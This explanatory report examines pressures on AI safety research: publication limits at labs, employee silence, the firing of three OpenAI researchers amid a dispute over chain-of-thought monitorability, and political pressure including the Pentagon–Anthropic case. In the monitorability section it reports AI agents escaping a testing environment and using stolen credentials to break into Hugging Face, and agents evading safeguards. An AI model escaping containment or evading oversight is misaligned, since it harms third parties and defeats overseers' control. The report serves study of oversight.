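Before the crisis of November 2023, Altman had objected to a safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI. Its co-author Helen Toner was then on OpenAI's board. She was not an employee and did not need the company's permission to publish. Even so, an employee who heard that the chief executive had rebuked a director over a paper might hesitate to write a critical one.

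The third account concerns OpenAI's economic research team, part of which the company had taken from AGI Readiness a year before Tom Cunningham left the team in September 2025. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces part of a Wired report in which four people said that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. In a parting message to colleagues, Cunningham reportedly wrote that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. He declined to speak to Wired. Gizmodo reports that he now works at METR.

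Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered Cunningham's concerns in an internal memo. He wrote that he did not want the company to avoid difficult subjects, but that because it puts AI into the world, people expect it to "build the solutions" as well as point out problems. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, OpenAI also said it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work to cover how people use AI and how it affects society.

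Kwon's argument gives OpenAI a good reason to work on remedies, but not to withhold a finding until it has one. If economists at the company discovered that AI was eliminating a certain kind of job, governments and workers would want to know before anyone had worked out what to do. Neither the memo nor the public parts of Cunningham's message show that OpenAI suppressed such a finding. Almost all the later coverage repeats Wired's report, so it adds little independent support.

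Researchers at Google DeepMind have complained, as have researchers at OpenAI. In April 2025, current and former DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the company had made it harder to publish. It now waited six months before releasing papers on generative AI that it considered strategic. Some former researchers said it was especially reluctant to release work that helped competitors or made its Gemini models look bad. A person close to the company said the stricter review stopped researchers from wasting time on papers it would never approve. The company still published hundreds of papers a year.

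In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed or discouraged research on harm to children who used its virtual-reality products. Sattizahn said that Meta's legal staff had screened and altered research. Meta rejected the claims, saying that they relied on documents selected to create a false impression, and said that it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues in its virtual-reality division since 2022. Like AI safety researchers at companies, these employees were studying harm from their employer's products, though their research was on users rather than the dangers of AI models.

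Companies do sometimes allow criticism of their industry. The review by Deng and colleagues has nine authors, five of whom work at Microsoft Research, and its conclusions about how technology companies treat responsible-AI work are unflattering. It does not single out Microsoft, which may have made it easier to approve.

### Whether safety research declined

These accounts don't establish whether OpenAI, or any other developer, published fewer safety papers after its disputes. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. But that period ended about two months after OpenAI closed the Superalignment team. A paper can take months to write and review, so the count is too early to show the closure's effect.

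Counting papers by company would also treat a researcher's move to a competitor as a loss. Suppose 30 safety researchers at one company each write one paper a year. Then 14 leave, and ten of those keep writing at the same rate for competitors. The company's output falls from 30 papers to 16, or 47 per cent, while the field's output falls only from 30 to 26, or 13 per cent. A better study would follow researchers between employers and also count their replacements' work.

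Even then, fewer papers could mean several things. OpenAI said it wanted to put more effort into testing models in development, and much of that work might appear in system cards instead of papers. A team could also publish less while preventing more harm, or publish many papers while avoiding subjects that would embarrass its employer. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need a list of proposed projects and what happened to each one.

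### Explanations other than conflict

Some of these losses might have happened without any internal dispute. Better offers from competitors could explain some of the 2024 departures from OpenAI, but not those of people who gave other reasons and sacrificed something to do so. Kokotajlo, for example, said he had given up his shares so that he could criticise the company.

Managers may also have valued the research less than its supporters did. Prominent scientists such as Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun said at the time that AGI was decades away and that its threat was exaggerated. An executive who agreed with them in 2024 could have refused chips to the Superalignment team without ill will. But OpenAI had publicly described superintelligence as a possible threat to humanity, so it would still have needed to explain why it had changed its mind about the 20 per cent.

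Commercial secrecy explains some limits on publication well. A paper on making a model safer may reveal how the company trained it, and a six-month delay gives competitors less chance to copy the method. Secrecy is a weaker explanation when a company holds back evidence of harm. An estimate of how many jobs AI might eliminate would give a competitor little technical help, although it could contain confidential customer data. If reviewers approve favourable findings and block unfavourable ones that use the same methods and data, they are probably protecting the company's reputation.

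Legal caution is harder to separate from the desire to avoid embarrassment. Lawyers have a duty to protect users' privacy and to stop researchers from making claims their data cannot support. They also know that a study warning of danger could be used as evidence against the company in a later lawsuit. That gives a company a reason to weaken a report, or to avoid commissioning the study at all, even if its managers and researchers get along well.

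## Are safety researchers afraid to raise concerns?

Many concerns are never raised, so managers never have a request to refuse or a paper to block. Management researchers use the term "employee silence" for withholding a work-related concern from people who could act on it.

Employees in ordinary workplaces often keep concerns to themselves. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 85 per cent recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Their most common reason was fear of being seen as troublemakers or complainers. Fewer mentioned punishment, and some expected that speaking up would change nothing. Staff may therefore still withhold many of their concerns even if they believe their company will never punish them.

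*Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) studied people's unspoken rules about when it is safe to speak up. Many employees believe they shouldn't criticise something the boss may have helped create, raise a problem without solid data or a solution, go over the boss's head, or embarrass the boss in front of others. Many also assume that speaking up will hurt their careers. People can hold these beliefs even if they have never seen their current manager punish anyone. Those who held them more strongly kept quiet more often, even after accounting for other influences.

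The rule about having solid data before raising a concern could be especially harmful in a safety team, because a danger may first appear as a few odd results. Suppose an evaluator notices that in 3 of 500 transcripts, a model's written reasoning breaks off just before it does something forbidden. If she waits until she can explain the pattern, the company may already have released the model. She also won't find out whether her manager would have welcomed an early warning.

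### The claim that 82 per cent of AI workers stay silent

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82 per cent of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. The survey also found that 54 per cent had done so more than once.

The figure covers concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so it is weaker evidence about safety than the headline suggests. An engineer who kept quiet while a colleague exaggerated a product's accuracy would count alongside one who hid evidence of a dangerous model. Mousicos describes the respondents as people working directly on the technology, which could include someone adding a chatbot to a bank's website. Her description leaves out how many people answered, how the agency found them, and whether any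 of them worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Without those facts, nobody can use the survey to estimate how many safety researchers at these companies are afraid to speak.

Even with a perfect sample, asking whether workers have ever withheld a concern would not show how often they do so. If a worker has a 5 per cent chance of withholding a concern each month, independent of other months, the chance that she does so at least once in three years is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or about 84 per cent. The chance that she does so more than once is about 54 per cent. These results are almost the same as the survey's, so its figures could describe people who usually speak up or a group in which many people keep quiet every week.

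The 82 per cent is also close to the 85 per cent that Milliken and colleagues found in other businesses more than 20 years earlier. The two studies had different questions and participants, but the similarity is a reason not to treat the newer figure as a sign that AI companies are unusually repressive.

The reasons people gave are more specific to the industry. Asked why they had stayed silent, 42 per cent mentioned fear of blacklisting and 40 per cent mentioned fear of losing shares. Regardless of whom Movchan Agency surveyed, the fear of losing shares makes sense at a frontier developer. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will and that they could lose lucrative future payouts.

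*Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a campaign document, reports interviews with current and former insiders at frontier developers, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures. This might be an example of one of Detert and Edmondson's unspoken rules, since asking how to report a problem could suggest that the person has one to report. The campaigners want companies to publish their policies, so they had a reason to emphasise such answers.

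Other employees have raised concerns and been discouraged by the response. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people who said staff had warned OpenAI's leaders and board about weak security, starting before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. In August 2026, according to one source, a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improving security. The warnings may have contributed to that decision, but an employee who saw nothing change for several years could reasonably have stopped giving them.

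### The dispute over monitorability at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had spoken up repeatedly. The case began with a technical disagreement about how much of a model's reasoning people should be able to read. The dismissals may have influenced whether their colleagues raise concerns.

Since late 2024, OpenAI's reasoning models have written out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. A 2025 paper led by Korbak and Balesni, written before they joined OpenAI, argued that developers should preserve this view of how AI agents make decisions. Its co-authors included Wang and leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These details come from the fullest account of the dispute, the Wall Street Journal article *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers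 their jobs*, published by Hindustan Times.

A conventional language model passes information through a series of layers, produces a token (a word or part of a word) at the last layer, and then starts again. In GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, some information returns from a later layer to an earlier one, so the model can use the same layers two or more times before it writes anything. Engineers call this recurrent depth. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, a model with 100 layers used twice may reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while needing less memory. But more of the reasoning happens between written tokens, where people cannot read it.

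OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report on Astra that the model's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. In one independent test, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without writing down its reasoning were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If that model succeeded at 20 per cent of such tasks, for example, Astra would succeed at about 68 per cent.

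Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that critics had overstated the change. He said Astra's sequential computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but he shared the worry that competitors might race to build models that nobody could monitor. Safety researchers feared that a modest amount of looping in Astra would lead to much more in later models.

During the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel with about two dozen members, including Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without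 company secrets.

The subject became public on 1 September, when the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI to ask how it had assessed the effect of recurrent depth on oversight, and why it had deployed a less monitorable model within weeks of discovering that its agents had evaded safeguards. The researchers' general concern was therefore public by the time of the dismissals, although the details of OpenAI's designs were still secret.

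### The Hugging Face inquiry and the leak investigation

While Balesni worked on his proposal, Korbak was helping to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face. AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the company's servers, looking for information they needed for a task (Associated Press, 2026). Much of what people know about the attack comes from the agents' chains of thought, so the investigation gave researchers an example of what they would lose if models stopped writing down their reasoning.

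OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate, but its staff disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside organisations from viewing OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and made Korbak its main technical contact. METR then hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help interpret the records, so Korbak's job involved talking to Greenblatt, who was discussing monitorability with Balesni.

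Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. METR published its report in late August.

Within weeks of The Information's article, OpenAI announced an internal investigation into the leak. Its security staff called in Korbak, Balesni, Wang and others, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' conversations with him. The investigators found that some had set their Signal messages to disappear.

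Greenblatt denies giving The Information confidential material, and all three researchers deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. About a week after the first interviews, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. on the same day and fired them.

### The reasons each side gives

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports posts in which Korbak and Balesni described what OpenAI had told them, and Financial Express quotes Wang's account. The three explanations differ.

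| Researcher | Reason the researcher recalls hearing | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she reported opening a sensitive email by mistake |

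Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He and Balesni later told the Journal that OpenAI's leaders had cited their disappearing messages as a reason for the dismissals. This seems to conflict with Korbak's statement that the only reason he heard was the way he communicated with METR, although the leaders may have meant the disappearing messages. An OpenAI spokeswoman said using Signal was not approved but was not the sole reason for the dismissals.

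In Wang's case, the spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself, but the company may have objected to something Wang did with it. Wang says that she had asked the IT department to remove her access nearly a year earlier, that she did not share the email's contents, and that she told the executive about her mistake within minutes.

The three published a letter to OpenAI's board and several of its safety and advisory bodies on 8 October, and OpenAI replied publicly the next morning, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve monitorability and protect open discussion between its researchers and other safety organisations. They also asked for written rules on working with outsiders, so that employees would not have to guess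 what the company allowed.

OpenAI's research leaders replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said there had been a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but did not say what it was. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns and said they would remain extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They also praised the three researchers' contributions and agreed with the letter that preserving monitorability required an industry-wide commitment.

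### What both sides accept and what remains in dispute

Both sides accept that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers after an investigation, that the matter involved outside contact and the use of Signal, and that the researchers had openly raised safety concerns. They also agree in principle that monitorability is valuable. But in a passage of their letter quoted by Understanding AI, the researchers go further, saying that companies relying on monitorability for safety should not make changes that reduce it further. OpenAI did not commit to this in its statement of 9 October.

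OpenAI and the three fired researchers disagree about whether the researchers mishandled information and whether OpenAI's stated reasons for firing them were the real ones. The three told NPR that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out or working with outsiders (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI denies this. Its statement did not accuse any of them of being The Information's source, and they said in their letter that they were not.

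The evidence that the dismissals were retaliation is circumstantial. All three had publicly voiced alarm, were working on subjects awkward for OpenAI, and lost their jobs on the same day for reasons that did not match. Zvi reports that Korbak had been one of the more vocal people inside OpenAI about Astra's lack of monitorability. Korbak believes the company dismissed him for this.

Some of the facts fit OpenAI's explanation at least as well. A single investigation can find different violations by different people. If OpenAI had simply wanted to punish employees for expressing alarm, it could have chosen any of the 330 who had signed "Pacing the Frontier". Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and glad that the company allowed him to say so. The researchers' own letter describes an open culture that lasted until the week of the dismissals.

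OpenAI also has legitimate reasons to protect its designs. Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access similar to an employee's, but told its own employees not to share model architectures with METR because the risk of a leak was high. On 13 October, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of a man who was then an OpenAI engineer, on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The case shows that OpenAI's fear of insiders was not just an excuse, although planting a microphone is very different from talking to an evaluator.

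Disappearing messages make the dispute harder to resolve. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and they protect a conversation if someone later steals a phone. But they also destroy the record an employer would need to check whether an employee had shared a secret, so an innocent researcher who followed ordinary security advice could lose her best evidence.

It is also possible that the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked if they had been less critical. The company's explanation would then be true but incomplete, and the researchers would be right that they lost their jobs because of their advocacy. Checking this would require comparing their treatment with that of less critical employees who broke the same rules.

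### Why colleagues might fall silent even if OpenAI is right

Most of the researchers' former colleagues cannot see the investigators' evidence. They know that three prominent critics are gone and that the company denies retaliating against them. But Understanding AI points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons not to admit it. Employees can therefore learn very little from the denial, even if it is true.

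An invented example shows how much this can matter. Nadia, a safety researcher, at first thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that her employer punishes persistent critics. Then the company dismisses three critics on one day. She thinks a company that punishes critics has a 20 per cent chance of doing this in a given year, and a fair company only a 2 per cent chance, because it would need to find real misconduct by all three.

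Bayes' rule says how she should revise her belief. She multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the event under that explanation, and then works out what share of the total comes from the explanation she fears:

(0.05 × 0.20) ÷ (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.34

Nadia's suspicion that the company retaliated rises from 5 to 34 per cent. The company then denies it. She thinks a fair company would certainly deny retaliation and one that had retaliated would do so 95 per cent of the time, so the denial lowers her estimate only to 33 per cent.

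To decide whether to speak, she also needs to estimate the risk to herself. Suppose that raising an awkward concern would give her a 30 per cent chance of losing her job if her company punishes people for speaking up, and a 1 per cent chance if it treats them fairly. Her estimated risk is the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to be working at each kind of company.

| What Nadia knows | Chance that the company punishes critics | Her estimated risk of losing her job if she speaks |
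|---|---|---|
| Nothing has happened yet | 5% | 2.5% |
| The company has dismissed three critics | 34% | 11% |
| The company has also denied retaliation | 33% | 11% |
| An independent reviewer has also confirmed the misconduct | 5% | 2.5% |

If the company is fair, Nadia's real risk is 1 per cent. But she cannot know that, so it is reasonable for her to act on the 11 per cent. She might accept that risk to report a model that was about to help someone make a weapon, but not to mention three odd transcripts that will probably turn out to be harmless. Early and uncertain warnings would then be the first to disappear, although they give a safety team the most time to act.

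The last row of the table assumes that the reviewer would confirm the misconduct 90 per cent of the time if it had happened, and 10 per cent of the time if the company had invented it. The reviewer's finding is useful evidence because it would probably differ between the two cases. Nadia would learn nothing from a reviewer who always backed the company. Zvi similarly argues that OpenAI had reason to endorse the letter's requests whether or not it meant it. He thinks OpenAI can reassure its staff only with signals that require a sacrifice or are credible for some other reason, and suggests that clear rules on outside contact would be an early test.

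Colleagues' reactions will depend on what they already believed. Under the same assumptions, someone who started with a 1 per cent suspicion would put her own risk at about 3.5 per cent after the denial, while someone who started at 20 per cent would put it at about 21 per cent.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of two Superalignment researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2024 over alleged leaks, says the company used a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board. Zvi warns in *OpenAI #8* that this is only his side of the story, but employees who find it plausible will be quicker to suspect retaliation the next time.

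Nadia could also stay silent without suspecting retaliation. An employee who believes everything OpenAI has said still learns that contact with a safety organisation can end in dismissal, and she doesn't know exactly what the three researchers did wrong. The obvious way to protect her job is to avoid such contact, or at least to have less of it than the company allows. The researchers asked for written rules to address this problem, and their former colleagues need those rules whichever side is right about the dismissals.

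This kind of caution would affect conversations with outsiders more than those inside the company. An employee might criticise a test in a team meeting but give METR only brief answers. That would weaken outside evaluation, because evaluators rely partly on staff to tell them where to look.

### Whether colleagues have fallen silent

The most direct evidence comes from Korbak, who told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. In the letter, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three wrote that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made colleagues "afraid to speak". They are well placed to hear such fears, since people may confide in someone who has left. But they also have an interest in showing that OpenAI harmed its culture, and they did not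 say how many colleagues had told them this.

Zvi observed soon after the dismissals that people at OpenAI had not commented on them in public. Fear could explain their silence, but the silence alone doesn't show that they were afraid. They may have wanted to respect the three researchers' privacy, or company lawyers may have advised them not to comment. Some may also have believed the company, or felt that they knew too little to take a side.

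After the dismissals, several employees still spoke anonymously to Mills for her November report on OpenAI and Anthropic. If people who used to criticise OpenAI under their own names now do so only anonymously, they have become less candid in one sense, although the public may hear as much criticism as before.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify pulling back from outside auditors. Later in October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. The announcement is some evidence against this fear, but it was about a pilot that OpenAI had already run. A better test is whether the contracts OpenAI promised on 9 October give evaluators lasting access, and whether staff speak freely when evaluators are present.

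A good survey could measure fear more directly. AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees, has developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks what stops people from speaking up and how their companies handle concerns. To exclude impostors, it asks about small details that only someone inside these companies would know. It suits this question much better than a survey of AI workers in general.

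The AIWI survey would still not show how the dismissals affected OpenAI. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI says it will not compare companies. People with a grievance may also be more willing to answer. A study of the dismissals would need to ask the same questions repeatedly at several companies. If the share of OpenAI researchers who raised their most recent concern fell from 70 to 50 per cent, while the share at other companies fell from 70 to 65 per cent, the dismissals might account for up to 15 points of OpenAI's 20-point fall. That assumes no other change was unique to OpenAI, which is doubtful in a year with so many incidents. The study would also need answers collected before October, because people's memories of how freely they once spoke are a poor substitute.

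Frightened employees may not trust a promise of anonymity, so researchers can use a list experiment, which doesn't ask anyone to admit to anything directly. They randomly divide employees into two groups and show one group four harmless statements, such as "I worked last weekend". The other group also sees a fifth, "I withheld a safety concern last month". Each person reports only how many statements are true. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, about 30 per cent of the second group withheld a concern. But with 200 people in each group and answers that typically differ from the average by about one statement, the margin of error is around 20 percentage points. A single safety team is far too small, although a whole company's research staff might be large enough.

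OpenAI and METR could also use their own records to count how often staff contacted METR through approved channels before and after the dismissals, and how often those messages included bad news that METR had not asked for. If staff volunteered less bad news but answered routine questions as before, that would suggest they had become more guarded. New rules on outside contact could cause a similar change, so the researchers would also have to ask staff what they had decided not to send.

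## What does political pressure do to safety research?

People who cannot fire a researcher can also make her cautious. If a minister, senator or White House adviser publicly attacks a company, cancels its contracts or demands its records, its safety team may change what it studies without being told to. Political scientists and sociologists have measured similar reactions in government agencies and universities. They did not study AI developers, but their results give some idea of how large the effects can be and how they arise.

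### Civil servants under leaders they disagree with

Richardson (2017), in *The Politicization of Federal Agencies and Its Consequences*, defined politicisation as concentrating influence over policy among political appointees, whom the president or a department head can remove at any time. He argued that politicisation reduces an agency's expertise because experienced civil servants leave and those who remain make less effort to learn about their field.

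In a 2019 article Richardson tested this with a survey of federal executives. The data probably came from a poll of 3,551 officials described in *2014 Survey on the Future of Government Service* (Lewis and Richardson 2015). Civil servants who disagreed with the appointees' policies were more likely to think their agency was politicised. Those who thought it was politicised were more likely to leave and less likely to do things that build expertise. In a review of this research, the political scientist Rachel Potter describes what appears to be the same survey and gives two examples of these activities, attending training seminars and consulting outside experts. OpenAI's dismissals may also have discouraged safety researchers from talking to outside experts.

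Richardson's survey has the same weakness as some of the studies of team conflict, in that the same person answered both questions. Turnover figures avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the agency. About 7,000 senior managers run the US civil service from day to day, and Vanderbilt University (2017) reported that their turnover rate rises from 8 to 8.6 per cent under a new administration. In agencies whose outlook clashes with the new president's, it rises to 10.2 per cent. An agency with 1,000 such managers would lose 102 instead of 80, so the great majority stay even in those agencies.

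It is harder to tell whether the people who stay do worse work. *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) measured this for procurement officers, who award and oversee government contracts. The study matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations, and linked more than 15,000 officers to about 1.08 million contracts. Because the presidency changed parties during those years, the study could compare the same officer's contracts with and without a president from the officer's own party.

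The average contract cost 18.6 per cent more than planned. An officer's overruns were about 1.1 percentage points higher when her party was out of power than when it was in power. On a contract with a planned cost of $1 million, that adds about $11,000 to a typical overrun of $186,000. The gap was 1.8 points for contracts worth at least $25,000, which tend to be more complicated, and 0.4 points for smaller contracts, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The officer's own effort probably matters more when a job requires judgement, as most safety research does.

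Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that managers gave politically mismatched officers more contracts or harder ones, or that politics affected civil servants' promotions. In a separate survey, federal employees reported working harder and identifying more with their agency's mission when their party held the White House. The researchers call this a morale effect, though they describe the survey evidence as only suggestive. If they are right, politics can reduce people's effort even when nobody has threatened them. A safety team might therefore do worse work after its chief executive took a political position its members disliked, although the results for procurement officers suggest the loss would be modest.

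The harm may also take time to appear. Krause and Lewis (2024) compared whole agencies and found that those at odds with the president performed worse, but only after his first year, and the gap grew over the rest of his term. Their paper is a draft and reports correlations. Still, a study of an AI company a few months after a political shift could miss most of the effect.

Disagreement between staff and political leaders also slows an agency down, which may be a good thing. Potter describes a study in which agencies issued rules more slowly as the ideological gap between career staff and agency heads widened. The study attributed the delay to agencies gathering more information and reviewing comments. A safety team that distrusted its leaders' political motives might likewise check its results more carefully before handing them over.

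### How scientists react to a public attack

Researchers whose work politicians attack are under more pressure than civil servants who dislike a president. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed cutting off five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. Four of the grants were for studies of sexual behaviour. The House of Representatives rejected the proposal by two votes. In October a congressional staff member accidentally sent the NIH a list of more than 250 other grants, mostly for research on sex and drug use. The NIH reviewed every grant on the list, defended them all and withdrew no money.

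Two to three years later, the sociologist Joanna Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers and surveyed all 162 about what they had done since (*The Chilling Effect*, Kempner, 2008). Of the 82 who replied to the survey, 51 per cent had removed potentially controversial words from later grant applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'." Another 7 per cent had reframed a study to make it less sensitive, and 17 per cent had dropped a study or decided not to renew it. Four people changed jobs because of the controversy, including one who left academic research.

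The researchers who replied may have been the ones the attack affected most. But even if none of the 80 who didn't reply changed anything, about 26 per cent of the whole group removed words and about 12 per cent reframed or dropped a study. A more serious limitation is that Kempner had no comparison group. Some researchers would have dropped projects in those years anyway, and she relied on the researchers' own explanations of why they dropped them.

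More than half of the respondents thought the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sex, but only a third thought the controversy had made them less likely to get NIH money themselves. Kempner's explanation is that many believed they could keep their funding by choosing their words and topics carefully. About 10 per cent felt proud to be on the list, and another 37 per cent felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Some of them became more determined to finish their work, but also censored themselves.

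More recent surveys cover scientists in general. Welch and Johnson (*Self‑censorship, more stress, tougher recruiting*, 2026) surveyed 280 scientists at 131 American universities, including computer scientists, about the effects of the second Trump administration's policies. About half said they had become less motivated at work. Over half had reviewed or changed key words in research proposals, and 43 per cent had warned students or collaborators to be careful about what they said in public, according to a passage quoted in Techdirt's *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*.

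*The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (Ruediger and McCracken, 2026) reports the results of a national survey that the research organisation Ithaka S+R ran in autumn 2025. The survey asked about state laws, such as those restricting how universities deal with "divisive concepts". Times Higher Education describes a poll of 760 political scientists by the research group Bright Line Watch. The table compares how many people in each survey gave up a topic.

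| Survey | People who answered | Share who dropped or avoided a topic | Source of the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempner | 82 researchers whose grants came under attack | 17% | Criticism from members of Congress and a lobbying group |
| Welch and Johnson | 280 scientists in several fields | More than a third | Fear of consequences for work or career since January 2025 |
| Ruediger and McCracken | Researchers at US academic institutions | 20% | State laws and policies |
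| Bright Line Watch | 760 political scientists | About 20% | Mainly the political environment outside the university |

The questions differ too much for the percentages to show which kind of pressure is worst. Within Ruediger and McCracken's survey, though, 29 per cent of researchers in states with divisive-concepts or similar laws had avoided a topic because of state policy, compared with 20 per cent of all respondents. The laws may explain that gap, but these states probably differ from others in many ways. Some researchers may have avoided a topic for a month and others for good, but both count equally in the surveys.

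Academics have a particular reason to be careful because many of them depend on government grants. AI developers pay their safety researchers from company funds, so an official can rarely cut off a particular project and has to put pressure on the company instead.

### How pressure could reach a safety team

A government could seriously harm a developer's safety research without targeting it, by cancelling contracts and leaving the developer with less money for chips. The effect would depend on how managers divided the loss. For example, a company might spend $10 billion a year on computing and give 5 per cent of it, or $500 million, to safety research. If a lost contract forced it to cut $200 million and it cut everything in proportion, the safety team would lose $10 million, or 2 per cent of its computing budget. If managers took the whole amount from safety to protect customers and the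 next model, the team would lose 40 per cent.

Investigations and lawsuits could make people more careful about what they write down. When lawmakers ask for internal warnings, the engineer who wrote one may have to explain it to lawyers, and her managers may wish she had raised it in conversation. Spoken warnings are easier to forget or deny. A team that stopped putting warnings in writing would find it harder to learn from its mistakes, and outside evaluators would have fewer records to review.

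Officials can also influence the words a team uses. According to the environmental news site Grist, summaries of grants from the National Science Foundation now mention "climate change" less often and "extreme weather" more often. The decline is partly due to the agency approving fewer climate grants, but researchers also appear to be avoiding the phrase. Trent Ford, the state climatologist for Illinois, told Grist that leaving it out "feels dirty".

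A safety team could change how it describes its research without changing the research, for example by renaming its "bias" tests "reliability" tests. Most of the researchers Kempner studied thought their own wording changes were cosmetic, but some complained that the new language hid what a grant was for and made cutting-edge work hard to find in the NIH's database. A few said that the officials who advised them on wording were really asking for a different project.

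Policy and communications staff at an AI developer may review a paper before publication and ask the researcher to soften a sentence. They know which officials the company is negotiating with, and she may not, so she might not learn that the request began with a politician's complaint.

Answering politicians' questions also takes researchers' time. In October 2026, members of Congress sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions and gave it until 13 November, about 11 working days, to reply. If each set occupied two safety researchers for three days, the answers would take 66 researcher-days, a fifth of a 30-person team's time over that period. The true figure may be much lower because lawyers can answer many such questions, though only researchers can explain why a test missed something.

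### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-documented case of a government punishing an AI developer began with a contract under which the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. The company argued that AI models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated people's rights. The Pentagon replied that private companies should not be able to constrain military action.

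In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for companies that might expose military systems to sabotage or infiltration by an enemy. The government had never publicly applied it to an American company. President Trump also told federal agencies to stop dealing with the company. The White House called Anthropic "a radical left, woke company", according to KBC's *Trump administration illegally retaliated against Anthropic, judge rules*. Anthropic's executives said the designation could cost the company billions of dollars in lost business and damage to its reputation.

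Anthropic sued on 9 March. It argued that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety, in violation of its First Amendment right to free speech, and had given it no chance to dispute the designation. Government lawyers answered that the designation was a response to Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms, not to its views. They added that the Pentagon could not be sure how it could use Claude, and that military systems might stop working during an operation. These arguments appear in The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), a Reuters report.

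On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic without a trial, calling the measures "illegal and baseless" and permanently blocking the designation. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company due process. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose sweeping penalties on a critic.

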